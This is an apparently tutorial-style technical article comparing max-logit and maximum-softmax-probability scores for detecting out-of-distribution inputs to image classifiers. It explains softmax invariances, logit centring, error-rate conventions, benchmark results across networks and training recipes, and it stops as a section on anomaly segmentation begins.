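# Max-logit scores and the information lost by softmax normalization

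## What softmax keeps and what it discards

The max-logit score is a number, taken from a trained classifier, that indicates whether an input resembles the training data. A low score marks the input as unfamiliar, and the system using the classifier can then decline to answer or refer the input to a person. This check is necessary because a classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. A network trained on ten kinds of object will assign a photograph of an eleventh kind to one of the ten, often with a probability near 1. An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the population that supplied the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) otherwise. The OOD inputs that matter here mostly belong to classes absent from the training data.

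A neural network classifier ends in a simple piece of arithmetic. Its earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, the *feature vector* $h$. For each class $k$ the last layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ of the same length and a single number $b_k$, the bias. The *logit* of class $k$ is the dot product of the two vectors plus the bias,

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k,$$

and it can be any number, positive or negative. *Softmax* then exponentiates every logit and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities that add to one:

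$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights to lower the *cross-entropy loss*, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class.

The usual baseline for rejection is the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), the probability of the predicted class. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest logit instead and called it *MaxLogit*. Both are *post-hoc* scores, computed only from a trained network's outputs without changing its weights. With either score, the system accepts inputs that score above a threshold and rejects the rest.

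If the softmax outputs equalled the true class probabilities, no other score would do better than MSP at screening out wrong predictions. Cattelan and Silva (2023) cite this 1970 result in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. However, the result assumes that the input belongs to one of the listed classes. An input that belongs to none of them has no true probability vector over the list for softmax to match.

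### How to read the error rates

Most papers in this field report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly drawn in-distribution input and a randomly drawn OOD input in the right order, so guessing gives 50%. It depends only on how the inputs are ranked, so taking the logarithm of a score, for instance, doesn't change it.

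FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives, but authors disagree about which inputs are positives. Hendrycks and colleagues count the anomalies as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalies. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) and *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) instead count the in-distribution inputs as positives. Their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the in-distribution inputs.

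The two conventions can give very different figures for the same score. Suppose that 90 out of 100 OOD inputs score below every in-distribution input and the other ten score above every one. A threshold that admits 95% of the in-distribution inputs also admits those ten, so Wei's convention gives an FPR95 of 10%. To catch 95 of the OOD inputs, the threshold has to be above every in-distribution score, which flags all the in-distribution inputs too, so Hendrycks's convention gives 100%. The AUROC is 90% either way. Comparing an FPR95 from Hendrycks and colleagues with one from Wei and colleagues is therefore meaningless, even for the same network and test images.

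### Common level and scale

Papers on OOD detection often say that MSP is weak because softmax discards the magnitude of the logits, which is about half right. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detection methods for plant diseases, says that the softmax probability "normalizes away absolute logit magnitude". *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) says that softmax keeps the order of the logits "while discarding absolute magnitudes".

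Add the same constant $c$ to every logit. Each exponential grows by the factor $e^c$, their total grows by the same factor, and the two cancel. The logits (4, 0, −2, −2) and (9, 5, 3, 3) therefore give identical probabilities, with 0.98 at the top, although the largest logit is 4 in one case and 9 in the other. No calculation on the probabilities can tell these two vectors apart. What softmax discards is this *common level*, the mean of the logits, and in exact arithmetic it discards nothing else. The gap between any two logits survives as a log-ratio of probabilities:

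$$z_i - z_j = \log \frac{p_i}{p_j}.$$

Multiplying the logits does change the MSP. Halving (4, 0, −2, −2) lowers it from 0.98 to 0.81, while doubling raises it to 0.9997 and doubling again raises it to 0.9999999. Wei and colleagues prove that multiplying all logits by a number above 1 never changes the predicted class and never lowers its probability. This is also why cross-entropy training tends to lengthen logit vectors, since doing so can always reduce the loss on a correctly classified example a little further. But the MSP is much less sensitive to scale when it is already close to 1. It rises by 0.17 as the largest logit goes from 2 to 4, but by less than 0.0004 as that logit goes from 8 to 16.

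The distinction clears up an example in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Two three-class logit vectors, supposedly very different in magnitude and sharpness, have probabilities (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) and (0.70, 0.14, 0.16). The log-ratios of the probabilities determine the gaps between the logits. The top logit leads both others by 1.54 in the first vector, and by 1.61 and 1.48 in the second. If both vectors went through softmax at the same *temperature* (a number that all the logits can be divided by beforehand), they are about equally sharp, and only their common level can differ much.

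### The exact relation between the two scores

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the predicted class gives

$$\log \text{MSP} = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The last term is the *logsumexp* of the logits. It behaves like a softened maximum: it always lies above the largest logit, by at most the logarithm of the number of classes. Rearranged, the formula becomes

$$\text{MaxLogit} = \log \text{MSP} + \text{logsumexp}.$$

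Liu and colleagues derive this relation and propose using logsumexp, which they call negative energy, as a rejection score. They point out that familiar inputs tend to have both a high maximum logit and a high logsumexp. Because log MSP is the maximum logit minus the logsumexp, much of the evidence that an input is familiar cancels.

They illustrate this with two images and a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 photograph gets an MSP of 1.0, and a picture of a house number from the SVHN collection gets 0.99. Their logsumexp values are 11.19 and 7.11. The maximum logits must be close to these values, because the maximum logit differs from the logsumexp only by the logarithm of the MSP, which is close to 0 for both images. Wei and colleagues show a similar pair, one familiar image and one unfamiliar, for which both MSPs come out as 1.0.

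One pair of images proves little, however. Over the whole of SVHN, Liu and colleagues report a higher AUROC for MSP than for logsumexp (91.89% against 90.96%), but a worse FPR95 (48.49% against 35.59%). Averaged over six OOD collections, logsumexp is better on both measures, but it leads in AUROC by only one percentage point. These results weakly support their verdict that MSP is "no longer suitable for OOD detection". On a ten-class problem the cancellation is real, but how much it harms detection depends a good deal on which measure one cares about.

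The two scores can rank a pair of images in opposite orders. In a made-up example, a classifier with four classes gives each of two images logits that sum to zero.

| Image | Logits | MSP | log MSP | Logsumexp | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous | (9, 8, −8, −9) | 0.73 | −0.31 | 9.31 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar | (4, 0, −2, −2) | 0.98 | −0.02 | 4.02 | 4 |

The familiar image might be a dog that could belong to either of two similar breeds. The evidence for both breeds is strong, so they split the probability. The unfamiliar image offers modest evidence for one class and even less for the other three, so softmax gives that one class nearly all the probability. A threshold of 0.9 on the MSP rejects the dog and accepts the unfamiliar image, while a threshold of 6 on MaxLogit does the opposite.

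These numbers favor MaxLogit. They resemble real data only to the extent that classifiers split probability between similar classes on familiar inputs and produce low logits on unfamiliar ones. Such splits are more common when there are hundreds of classes. The right ranking also depends on what the score is used for. MSP's ranking is the right one for catching wrong answers, because the classifier misnames the breed about one time in four if its probabilities are accurate.

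### Where the information goes missing

The maximum logits of 9 and 4 can be recovered from the probabilities alone, although the table makes it look as if softmax had destroyed the difference between them. The logarithms of the dog's four probabilities are −0.31, −1.31, −17.31 and −18.31, with a mean of −9.31. Subtracting the mean from the largest gives 9. For the unfamiliar image, the log-probabilities are −0.02, −4.02, −6.02 and −6.02, with a mean of −4.02, and the same subtraction gives 4.

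This works because the logits sum to zero. Each log-probability is a logit minus the logsumexp. Averaged over the $K$ classes, that makes the mean logit minus the logsumexp, and when the mean logit is zero, the logsumexp is simply the mean log-probability with its sign reversed. Put into the identity above, this gives

$$\text{MaxLogit} = \log p_{\max} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p_k.$$

The evidence that an image is familiar lies in how firmly the network rules out the unlikely classes. For the dog, the two least likely classes have probabilities of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 1 × 10⁻⁸. For the unfamiliar image, the two least likely classes have probabilities of 0.0025 each. A score based only on the top probability misses almost all of this difference.

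The architecture doesn't require logits to sum to zero, but ordinary training pushes them in that direction. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. Since the probabilities add to one, the derivatives add to zero. Equivalently, as Kim (2026) explains in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, the loss has no slope in the direction that shifts all the logits equally. The gradient for each class's weight vector is that class's derivative times the feature vector $h$, so these gradients also add to zero for every input. Plain gradient descent can therefore change the individual weight vectors but not their sum.

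Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, and the loss does not counteract this shrinkage in the sum of the weight vectors. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) show in *Neural Mechanics* that the sum therefore falls exponentially towards zero, at a rate that depends on the strength of the decay and not on the data. They tested this on the last layer of VGG-16, an image network, during 100 passes through the Tiny ImageNet dataset, and the measured curves closely matched the predicted ones.

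How close to zero the sum gets depends on the training settings. Wei and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes with a weight decay of 0.0005, a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold twice, and momentum of 0.9, which speeds up the shrinkage about ten times. The sum would then shrink by a factor of roughly twenty million, according to the exponential formula. In the Tiny ImageNet setup, which has no momentum and a weaker decay of 0.0001, about two thirds of the initial sum would remain. Even that remainder may not matter much, because small random starting weights largely cancel when added up. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) describes image classifiers trained from small initial weights with weight decay throughout. Their weights on each feature sum to approximately zero over the classes.

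Cattelan and Silva use the same arithmetic to rescale logits even when a classifier outputs only probabilities, since log-probabilities minus their mean equal logits minus their mean. Most of the ImageNet classifiers they plotted have a mean logit close to zero, but a few do not. Their plot averages over all test images, so positive and negative values could cancel out, but it fits the theory's prediction.

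In networks of this kind, the loss happens after softmax, when someone keeps only the top probability or the computer rounds. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) describes how, for images altered to fool a classifier, limited precision stops the softmax output from changing as the largest logit increases further. In 32-bit arithmetic, the MSP is exactly 1 for every input whose top logit leads the runner-up by more than about 17. In 16-bit half precision, a lead of about 8 is enough. Small probabilities can vanish much sooner if they are saved to only a few decimals. To four places, the dog's probabilities are 0.7311, 0.2689, 0.0000 and 0.0000, and the last two can't be converted back to logits because zero has no logarithm. Storing the logits, or log-probabilities computed directly from them, makes it possible to compute MaxLogit later.

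Rounding can also break softmax's invariance to adding the same constant to every logit. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example with eleven logits, one of them 128.5 and the other ten 128. The top probability should be 0.142, but it becomes 0.091 if the number format rounds 128.5 to 128. Softmax ignores the logits' common level only while that level is small enough for the number format to preserve the differences between them.

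### When the recovery fails

The softmax probabilities let us recover the maximum logit minus the mean logit, but not the maximum logit itself. Kim shows this by splitting logsumexp into the mean logit plus the logsumexp of the centred logits, which are the logits minus their mean. The probabilities completely determine the centred term but contain no information about the mean.

A bias vector with a nonzero average adds the same constant to the mean logit of every input, so the recovered score is off by that constant. The threshold has to shift by the same amount, but the ranking of the inputs doesn't change, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same.

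Weight vectors with a nonzero average cause more trouble. As Stollenwerk and colleagues point out, the mean logit then contains the dot product of the average weight vector with the feature vector, and this product changes from input to input. Suppose it added 5 to every logit of the unfamiliar image in the table and nothing to the dog's logits. The unfamiliar image would then have logits (9, 5, 3, 3) and tie with the dog on MaxLogit, but the score recovered from its probabilities would still be 4.

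Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, can produce weights like that. It divides the step for each parameter by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients, so the steps don't sum to zero even when the gradients do. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, demonstrate the effect in language models, where the classes are the roughly 50,000 tokens of the vocabulary. In their smaller experiments, with models of 125 to 760 million parameters, the average of the token vectors under standard Adam was 63% to 82% as long as a typical token vector. A modified Adam that uses the same divisor for every token reduced this to between 1% and 3%. They attribute the effect to word frequency, because the running estimate is larger for common tokens than for rare ones. The effect should be weaker for an image collection with the same number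 of pictures in each class, though their experiments do not cover that case.

Developers of language models often add *Z-loss*, a penalty on the square of the logsumexp or of its distance from some target, to keep training stable. Kim shows that shifting all the logits by the same amount then changes the total loss, and Stollenwerk and colleagues note that the penalty does not bring the mean logit to zero. If the penalty held the logsumexp at one fixed value for every input, MaxLogit would equal log MSP plus a constant, and both scores would rank inputs for rejection in the same order. The penalty acts only on training data, so one would have to measure how close a given network comes to a constant logsumexp on unfamiliar inputs.

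Adding any fixed vector $v$ to the weight vectors of all classes changes each maximum logit by $v \cdot h$. In exact arithmetic, it does not change the probabilities on any input or the cross-entropy loss. MaxLogit can therefore flag different inputs as unfamiliar for two networks with identical predictions. It works as well as it does partly because of where initialization and weight decay happen to leave the weights.

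Subtracting the average weight vector from every class's weights removes the ambiguity. Stollenwerk and colleagues do this after each training step in language models, and it can also be done to a classifier that is already trained. The evidence on whether it improves the score is so far only indirect. Cattelan and Silva saw considerable gains from centring in the few ImageNet models whose mean logit was far from zero. However, they were looking for wrong predictions and had also normalized the length of the logit vectors, so their result only weakly suggests that centring would help with unfamiliar inputs. Computing the mean logit on a few hundred familiar and unfamiliar inputs shows whether it varies, and so whether centring could matter for a particular network.

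## Choosing a score when there are hundreds of classes

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks, and few photographs could plausibly belong to two of them. ImageNet-1K, the usual large-scale test, has a thousand, and many look alike, such as the breeds of dog. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MSP breaks down at this scale because softmax divides the probability among similar classes, as it did for the ambiguous dog in the previous section.

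If $m$ classes share the highest logit and every other logit is far lower, softmax gives each of the $m$ classes a probability of about $1/m$, however high the shared logit is. An input that matches two breeds equally well has a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of about 0.5, and one that matches four has an MSP of about 0.25, even when the maximum logit is the same.

The number of classes also has a separate effect that partly helps MSP. Every class adds to the total that softmax divides by. Suppose the top logit is 10 and all the others are 0. The MSP is 0.9996 with ten classes and 0.96 with a thousand. If the top logit drops to 7, the MSP is still 0.99 with ten classes but falls to 0.52 with a thousand. The MSP therefore follows the top logit more closely when there are more classes, so a thousand classes wouldn't hurt MSP much if they were all easy to tell apart.

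### Computing the score and setting the threshold

A classifier already finds the largest logit to name a class, so the MaxLogit score takes no extra computation. The only data the method has to store is one threshold. Setting the threshold involves running the network on a few thousand familiar images that it didn't train on, sorting their maximum logits, and taking the value that 5% of them fall below. The system will then accept about 95% of familiar inputs. The method needs no unfamiliar images, except to estimate how many unfamiliar inputs the system will accept.

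Logits have no fixed scale, so a max-logit threshold is valid only for the network it was chosen for. It has to be set again after any retraining, even of the last layer alone.

### From ten classes to a thousand

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the two scores on two copies of ResNet-50, a common convolutional image network. One was trained on ImageNet-1K and the other on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The unfamiliar inputs were photographs from other collections and three kinds of artificial image: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (every pixel value at one of two extremes) and computer-generated blobs. The table gives the AUROC in percent. The last column is for KL matching, a third score they devised to check their explanation.

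| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | MSP | MaxLogit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| | Rademacher noise | 89 | 98 | 93 |
| | Blobs | 80 | 79 | 99 |
| | Textures | 80 | 87 | 85 |
| | LSUN (scenes) | 75 | 77 | 79 |
| | Places365 (scenes) | 79 | 83 | 79 |
| | Mean as printed | 85.2 | 87.2 | 88.7 |
| Places365 | Gaussian noise | 93 | 96 | 93 |
| | Rademacher noise | 89 | 93 | 100 |
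| | Blobs | 72 | 98 | 93 |
| | Textures | 65 | 79 | 79 |
| | Places69 (other scenes) | 61 | 64 | 65 |
| | Mean as printed | 76.0 | 85.8 | 85.8 |

These figures come from the appendix. The table in the main text omits the blobs for ImageNet but lists MaxLogit's AUROC on them, 79%, in the row for Rademacher noise. The reported ImageNet mean for MSP, 85.2%, also looks wrong. The six results average 83.8%, which would make MaxLogit's lead about 3.5 points instead of 2.

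The ten-point gain on Places365 overstates MaxLogit's advantage, because about half of it comes from the blobs. On Places69, the hardest and most realistic of the five tests, MaxLogit gains only three points. Neither score is usable on that test, because catching 95% of the unfamiliar scenes means also flagging 89% of the ordinary ones with MaxLogit and 88% with MSP.

On CIFAR-10 the same authors found almost no difference, with an average AUROC of 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for MaxLogit. Other groups don't even agree on which score is ahead with ten classes. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 90.7% for MSP and 86.8% for MaxLogit. But MaxLogit had the better FPR95, at 47.9% against 53.2%. (Like Wei and colleagues, they count the familiar images as positives.)

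These two results are compatible. Subtracting the AUROC from 100% gives the share of unfamiliar images the system accepts, averaged over all acceptance rates for familiar images. That average is 13.2% for MaxLogit and 9.3% for MSP. With MaxLogit, the system accepts fewer unfamiliar images when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, but more at some stricter settings, which raises the average. A system that has to accept nearly all familiar images would do better with MaxLogit here, despite its lower AUROC.

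Ling, Chang and colleagues, in *CADRef*, tested a different network, a DenseNet-101, on CIFAR-10 and found MaxLogit better on both measures, with an AUROC of 94.7% against 92.4% and an FPR95 of 27.5% against 50.5%. With ten classes, the choice seems to depend on the network and test images. Park and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, where MaxLogit was better on both measures, with an AUROC of 90.1% against 86.9%.

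### Do look-alike classes explain the gain?

Hendrycks and colleagues designed KL matching to test their explanation. If split probability is normal for some classes, a split prediction should only count as suspicious when it differs from the usual split. For each class $k$, they average the probability vectors of all validation images that the network assigns to $k$. The result, $d_k$, is a template of what predictions for that class normally look like. The anomaly score of a new input with probabilities $p$ is its distance from the nearest template,

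$$\min_k \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{d_{k,j}},$$

where the sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two vectors are identical and grows as they differ.

Of the two made-up images in the previous section, the ambiguous dog had probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27 for its top two classes, and the unfamiliar image had 0.98 and 0.02. If the template for the top class is (0.79, 0.20, 0.005, 0.005), the dog's divergence from it is 0.02 and the unfamiliar image's is 0.16. KL matching therefore accepts the dog and rejects the unfamiliar image at any threshold between those two values, whereas MSP gives the unfamiliar image the higher confidence score.

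KL matching uses only softmax probabilities, and it did about as well as MaxLogit on both large collections. This supports the look-alike explanation, because accounting for how probability is usually split for each class was enough to close the gap with MaxLogit.

However, KL matching gives a prediction with probability 1 for class $k$ a score of $-\log d_{k,k}$, which is 0.24 for the template above. A photograph of the dog clear enough to produce this prediction would score as more anomalous than the unfamiliar image. The method also needs validation images and, for a thousand classes, a table of a million numbers, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues prefer MaxLogit.

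Later results fit the idea that templates help only when there are many classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compare about 40 detection methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*, with separate results for *near-OOD* images, which are hard to distinguish from the training classes, and the easier *far-OOD* images. On CIFAR-10, KL matching is eight or nine points worse than MSP on both kinds of image. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it is about two points worse. It beats MSP only on the full thousand classes, by 0.6 points on near-OOD images and 2.4 on far-OOD ones.

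A more direct test would vary how similar the classes are. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) come close to this in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*. They divided ImageNet's classes into familiar and unfamiliar groups in three ways and trained a ResNet-50 on each familiar group. The table shows the AUROC in percent for ordinary softmax training without any of the unfamiliar classes.

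| Familiar classes | Unfamiliar classes | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | Devices, vehicles, food | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Dog breeds | Other four-legged animals | 78.1 | 86.0 |
| Some hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| Some hunting dogs | Other hunting dogs | 70.2 | 73.2 |
| Mixed categories | Same categories, first group | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Mixed categories | Same categories, second group | 73.6 | 72.0 |

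MaxLogit gains eight or nine points when the familiar classes are all dogs and the unfamiliar images are not. The look-alike explanation predicts this gain, which appears even with far fewer than a thousand classes. The gain shrinks to three points when the unfamiliar images are also dogs. A likely reason is that a breed absent from training raises the logits of several training breeds at once. Its maximum logit is then high, while its softmax probability is split among those breeds. That split is misleading for familiar dogs, but here it correctly indicates an unfamiliar image.

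Bisgin and colleagues object to judging scores by AUROC because it ignores whether the classifier names the accepted images correctly. On the mixed categories, they set the threshold to let through 10% of the first unfamiliar group. The network then accepts and correctly names 54.0% of familiar images with MSP and 51.9% with MaxLogit, although MaxLogit has the better AUROC. At a limit of 1%, no MSP threshold works, because too many unfamiliar images get a probability that rounds to 1. With MaxLogit, the network can meet that limit and still accept and correctly name 21% of familiar images.

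### Images with several labels

Using softmax assumes that each image has exactly one correct class. A street photograph may contain a person, a dog and a car, and a multi-label classifier should report all three. Such classifiers usually pass each logit $z_k$ through the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z_k})$, which gives every class its own probability, and these probabilities don't have to add to one.

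Hendrycks and colleagues trained multi-label versions of ResNet-101 on two collections of everyday scenes, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO. They took unfamiliar images from 20 classes in a larger version of ImageNet, including dolphins, croissants and bamboo, after checking that neither collection contained those classes. MaxLogit reached an AUROC of 90.9% on VOC and 90.3% on COCO. The best alternative they tried was the local outlier factor, which compares how densely packed the data are around an input and around its neighbours, and it reached 68.4% and 70.2%. Averaging the logits instead of taking the largest gave 47.9% and 55.5%, close to guessing.

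Applying softmax to the COCO logits to compute an MSP lowered the AUROC by 19.6%. This is an extreme form of the look-alike problem. If a photograph contains three objects that the network recognises easily, each gets about a third of the probability, so the MSP falls as the number of familiar objects rises, and the photograph is scored as more anomalous.

The largest sigmoid probability gives the same ranking as MaxLogit, because the sigmoid always increases with the logit. MaxLogit is also better justified here than in single-label classifiers. With sigmoids, adding a constant to every logit changes the probabilities and therefore the loss, so training fixes the overall level of the logits, which softmax does not determine.

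However, one familiar object is enough to give the whole image a high score. A photograph of a person next to an animal the classifier was never trained to recognize will pass as familiar. Detecting the animal requires scoring each part of the image. Hendrycks and colleagues did this on street scenes and found that MaxLogit also outperformed MSP there.

### Better classifiers and better scores

Much of the apparent progress in rejection scores came from better classifiers. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks on some of the classes in six small benchmarks and tested how well they could detect images from other classes. MSP results in the earlier literature averaged 79.0% AUROC. Their better-trained networks averaged 92.8% with MSP and 94.6% with MaxLogit. Changing the score therefore added less than two of the roughly sixteen points, and the rest came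 from longer training, stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and similar improvements.

The gain from MaxLogit didn't grow with the number of classes. It was 3.5 points on CIFAR-10, with six training classes, and 0.3 points on TinyImageNet, with twenty. So look-alike classes can't fully explain MaxLogit's advantage. Vaze and colleagues attribute it to the length of the feature vector, which directly affects the logits and tends to be greater for familiar images.

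Across the small benchmarks, a classifier's accuracy on its own classes had a correlation of 0.95 with its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar classes. For ImageNet networks of many designs, the correlation was 0.88 when the unfamiliar classes were chosen to be hard and 0.63 when they were easy. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99. On TinyImageNet, better training raised a single network's accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2% and its MaxLogit AUROC from 69.6% to 83.0%. Anyone with a weak classifier should probably improve it before choosing a score.

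A serious exception is that some training techniques make MaxLogit much less effective. The torchvision library has two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50, and the newer set classifies ImageNet more accurately (80.9% against 76.2%). Yet Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, measured a MaxLogit AUROC of 83.0% with the older weights and only 72.8% with the newer ones. They retrained smaller networks with one change at a time and traced most of the drop to *label smoothing*, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all the classes equally, and *mixup*, which trains on blends of two images with labels blended in the same proportions.

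Label smoothing could do this because it penalizes very large leads for the correct logit. With ordinary labels, a larger lead always lowers the loss. With a smoothing strength of 0.1 and a thousand classes, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit leads the others by $\log 9001$, or about 9.1, and any larger lead raises it. If the logits sum to zero, the best maximum logit for every training image is therefore also about 9.1. Training discourages higher maximum logits on familiar images, but does nothing to lower them on unfamiliar ones.

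Xiong and colleagues found that the maximum logits of familiar images shrink by a larger fraction than those of unfamiliar ones. This can change which image scores higher, whereas an equal drop in all the logits would not. For example, if a familiar image's maximum logit falls by 40%, from 10 to 6, and an unfamiliar image's falls by 20%, from 8 to 6.4, the unfamiliar image now has the higher score.

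Most of the damage is in the last layer, so it can be partly repaired with little compute. Xiong and colleagues kept the newer ResNet-50's features and retrained only its last layer, without smoothing or mixup. The AUROC rose to 83.1% while the accuracy stayed at 80.3%, and a tenth of the training images was enough for much of the improvement. However, the FPR95 is still 63.1%, compared with 53.0% for the older weights.

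Vaze and colleagues, however, found that label smoothing helped MaxLogit, raising its AUROC on TinyImageNet from 78.4% to 83.0%. The two studies used different networks, unfamiliar images and numbers of classes, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. The result on full ImageNet is the safer guide for a classifier with hundreds of classes, but it would be worth checking on the network being used.

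### How the scores compare on current networks

For older convolutional networks on ImageNet, MaxLogit outperforms MSP mostly on far-OOD images, which are easier to detect. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K has a far-OOD AUROC of 89.6% with MaxLogit and 85.2% with MSP. On near-OOD images, the figures are 76.5% and 76.0%. With the 200-class subset, MaxLogit is one point better on far-OOD images and 0.4 points worse on near-OOD ones.

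Zhang and colleagues also test MSP computed after temperature scaling. It beats MaxLogit by less than a point on the near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and for each version of ImageNet. People comparing MSP with MaxLogit often leave out this option, which needs almost as little computation as either.

Ling and colleagues compared the scores on seven ImageNet networks, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The figures are percentages averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images.

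| Network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MaxLogit | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.1 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 65.0 |
| RegNetX-8GF | 78.3 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 63.8 |
| DenseNet-201 | 77.8 | 81.2 | 67.6 | 61.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.2 | 68.8 | 65.2 | 72.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.3 | 75.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| Swin-B | 77.8 | 70.9 | 67.1 | 67.7 |
| MaxViT-T | 80.4 | 77.2 | 63.5 | 57.3 |

MSP has the better AUROC on the last four networks. The training recipe seems a more plausible cause than the architecture. Three of the four are transformers, but ConvNeXt, which shows the largest drop of all, is convolutional. Xiong and colleagues also saw the same decline in torchvision's newer convolutional networks and transformers, and retraining the last layer helped both kinds. Settling the question would require comparing MSP and MaxLogit on these four networks before and after retraining their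 last layers.

Logsumexp, the score that Liu and colleagues proposed, does even worse than MaxLogit on these four networks. On ConvNeXt its AUROC is 52.9%, barely above guessing.

A generalized entropy score beats both MSP and MaxLogit in AUROC on all seven networks in the comparison. Its average AUROC is 83.2%, against 77.7% for MSP and 76.4% for MaxLogit. The score sums $p^\gamma(1-p)^\gamma$ over the largest class probabilities, and a low total indicates a familiar image. A small exponent $\gamma$ lets tiny probabilities contribute noticeably to the total. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the total is 2.04 for the ambiguous dog and 2.45 for the unfamiliar image, so the score ranks the dog as more familiar, as MaxLogit does, but uses only probabilities.

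The scores that do best overall also use the feature vector. Ling and colleagues' method measures how far an input's features are from the average for its predicted class, and averages 88.2%. But some of the strongest methods on convolutional networks are unreliable on other architectures. One that prunes and rescales the features before computing the logits reaches 90.1% on ResNet-50 but only 18.1% on ViT-B/16, where it ranks most pairs of images in the wrong order. MaxLogit is now a baseline that a new score should beat, though on recent networks MSP is often harder to beat.

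### A rule for choosing

MaxLogit is a good choice for a classifier with hundreds of classes if the classifier was trained with ordinary labels and most unfamiliar inputs will look unlike its classes. It is also a good choice for multi-label classifiers. MSP is the better first choice if training included label smoothing or mixup, or if most unfamiliar inputs will be closely related to the known classes. If MSP performs poorly, a higher temperature is worth trying before switching to another score. When the training recipe is unknown, as it often is with downloaded weights, generalized entropy is a sensible third candidate.

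These are only starting points, and checking them takes little extra compute because all three scores come from the same stored logits. The check needs a few hundred familiar images that the network didn't train on and a few hundred unfamiliar ones of the kind the system will receive, rather than noise or blobs. You can then set each score's threshold to accept the share of familiar images that the application needs, and count how many unfamiliar ones get through. This count matters more than the AUROC, which can favour a different score, as it did for Park and colleagues.

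If MSP was the wrong choice, the familiar images it rejects will come mainly from groups of similar classes, and each image's two or three largest probabilities will add up to nearly 1. MaxLogit would probably accept these images. If the probability is instead spread thinly over hundreds of classes, similar classes are not the cause of the rejections, and MaxLogit may reject the images too.

MaxLogit is a bad choice if many of the unfamiliar images it accepts have high logits for several classes at once. Such images have a low MSP, which would have helped to reject them. Another bad sign is a histogram in which the maximum logits of familiar images fall in a narrow band (which should be near 9 for a thousand classes and a label smoothing strength of 0.1), with those of unfamiliar images just below or among them. In that case, retraining the last layer with unsmoothed labels may help more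 than switching scores.

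## Scoring each pixel in image segmentation

A driving system needs to know where in the picture an unfamiliar object is. *Semantic segmentation* networks assign a class to every pixel, such as road, sidewalk or car. Many of these networks train on Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes with 19 classes, none of which is "dog". A network trained on it will label a dog's pixels as road, person, or a mix of several classes. Finding pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects is called *anomaly segmentation*.

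For $C$ classes and an image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, the network produces a block of logits $F$ with $C \times H \times W$ entries. Ordinary labeling picks the class with the largest logit at each pixel. Keeping the logit itself gives the max-logit map,

$$L_{h,w} = \max_c F_{c,h,w},$$

and a threshold turns this map into a mask of suspicious pixels. All the studies in this section count anomalous pixels as the positives, so FPR95 measures false alarms on ordinary pixels.

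### The CAOS benchmark

Some early test sets pasted unfamiliar objects into street photographs. A detector may identify these objects from signs of editing, such as light falling from the wrong direction. Hendrycks and colleagues built two datasets that avoid this problem, which together form the Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) benchmark.

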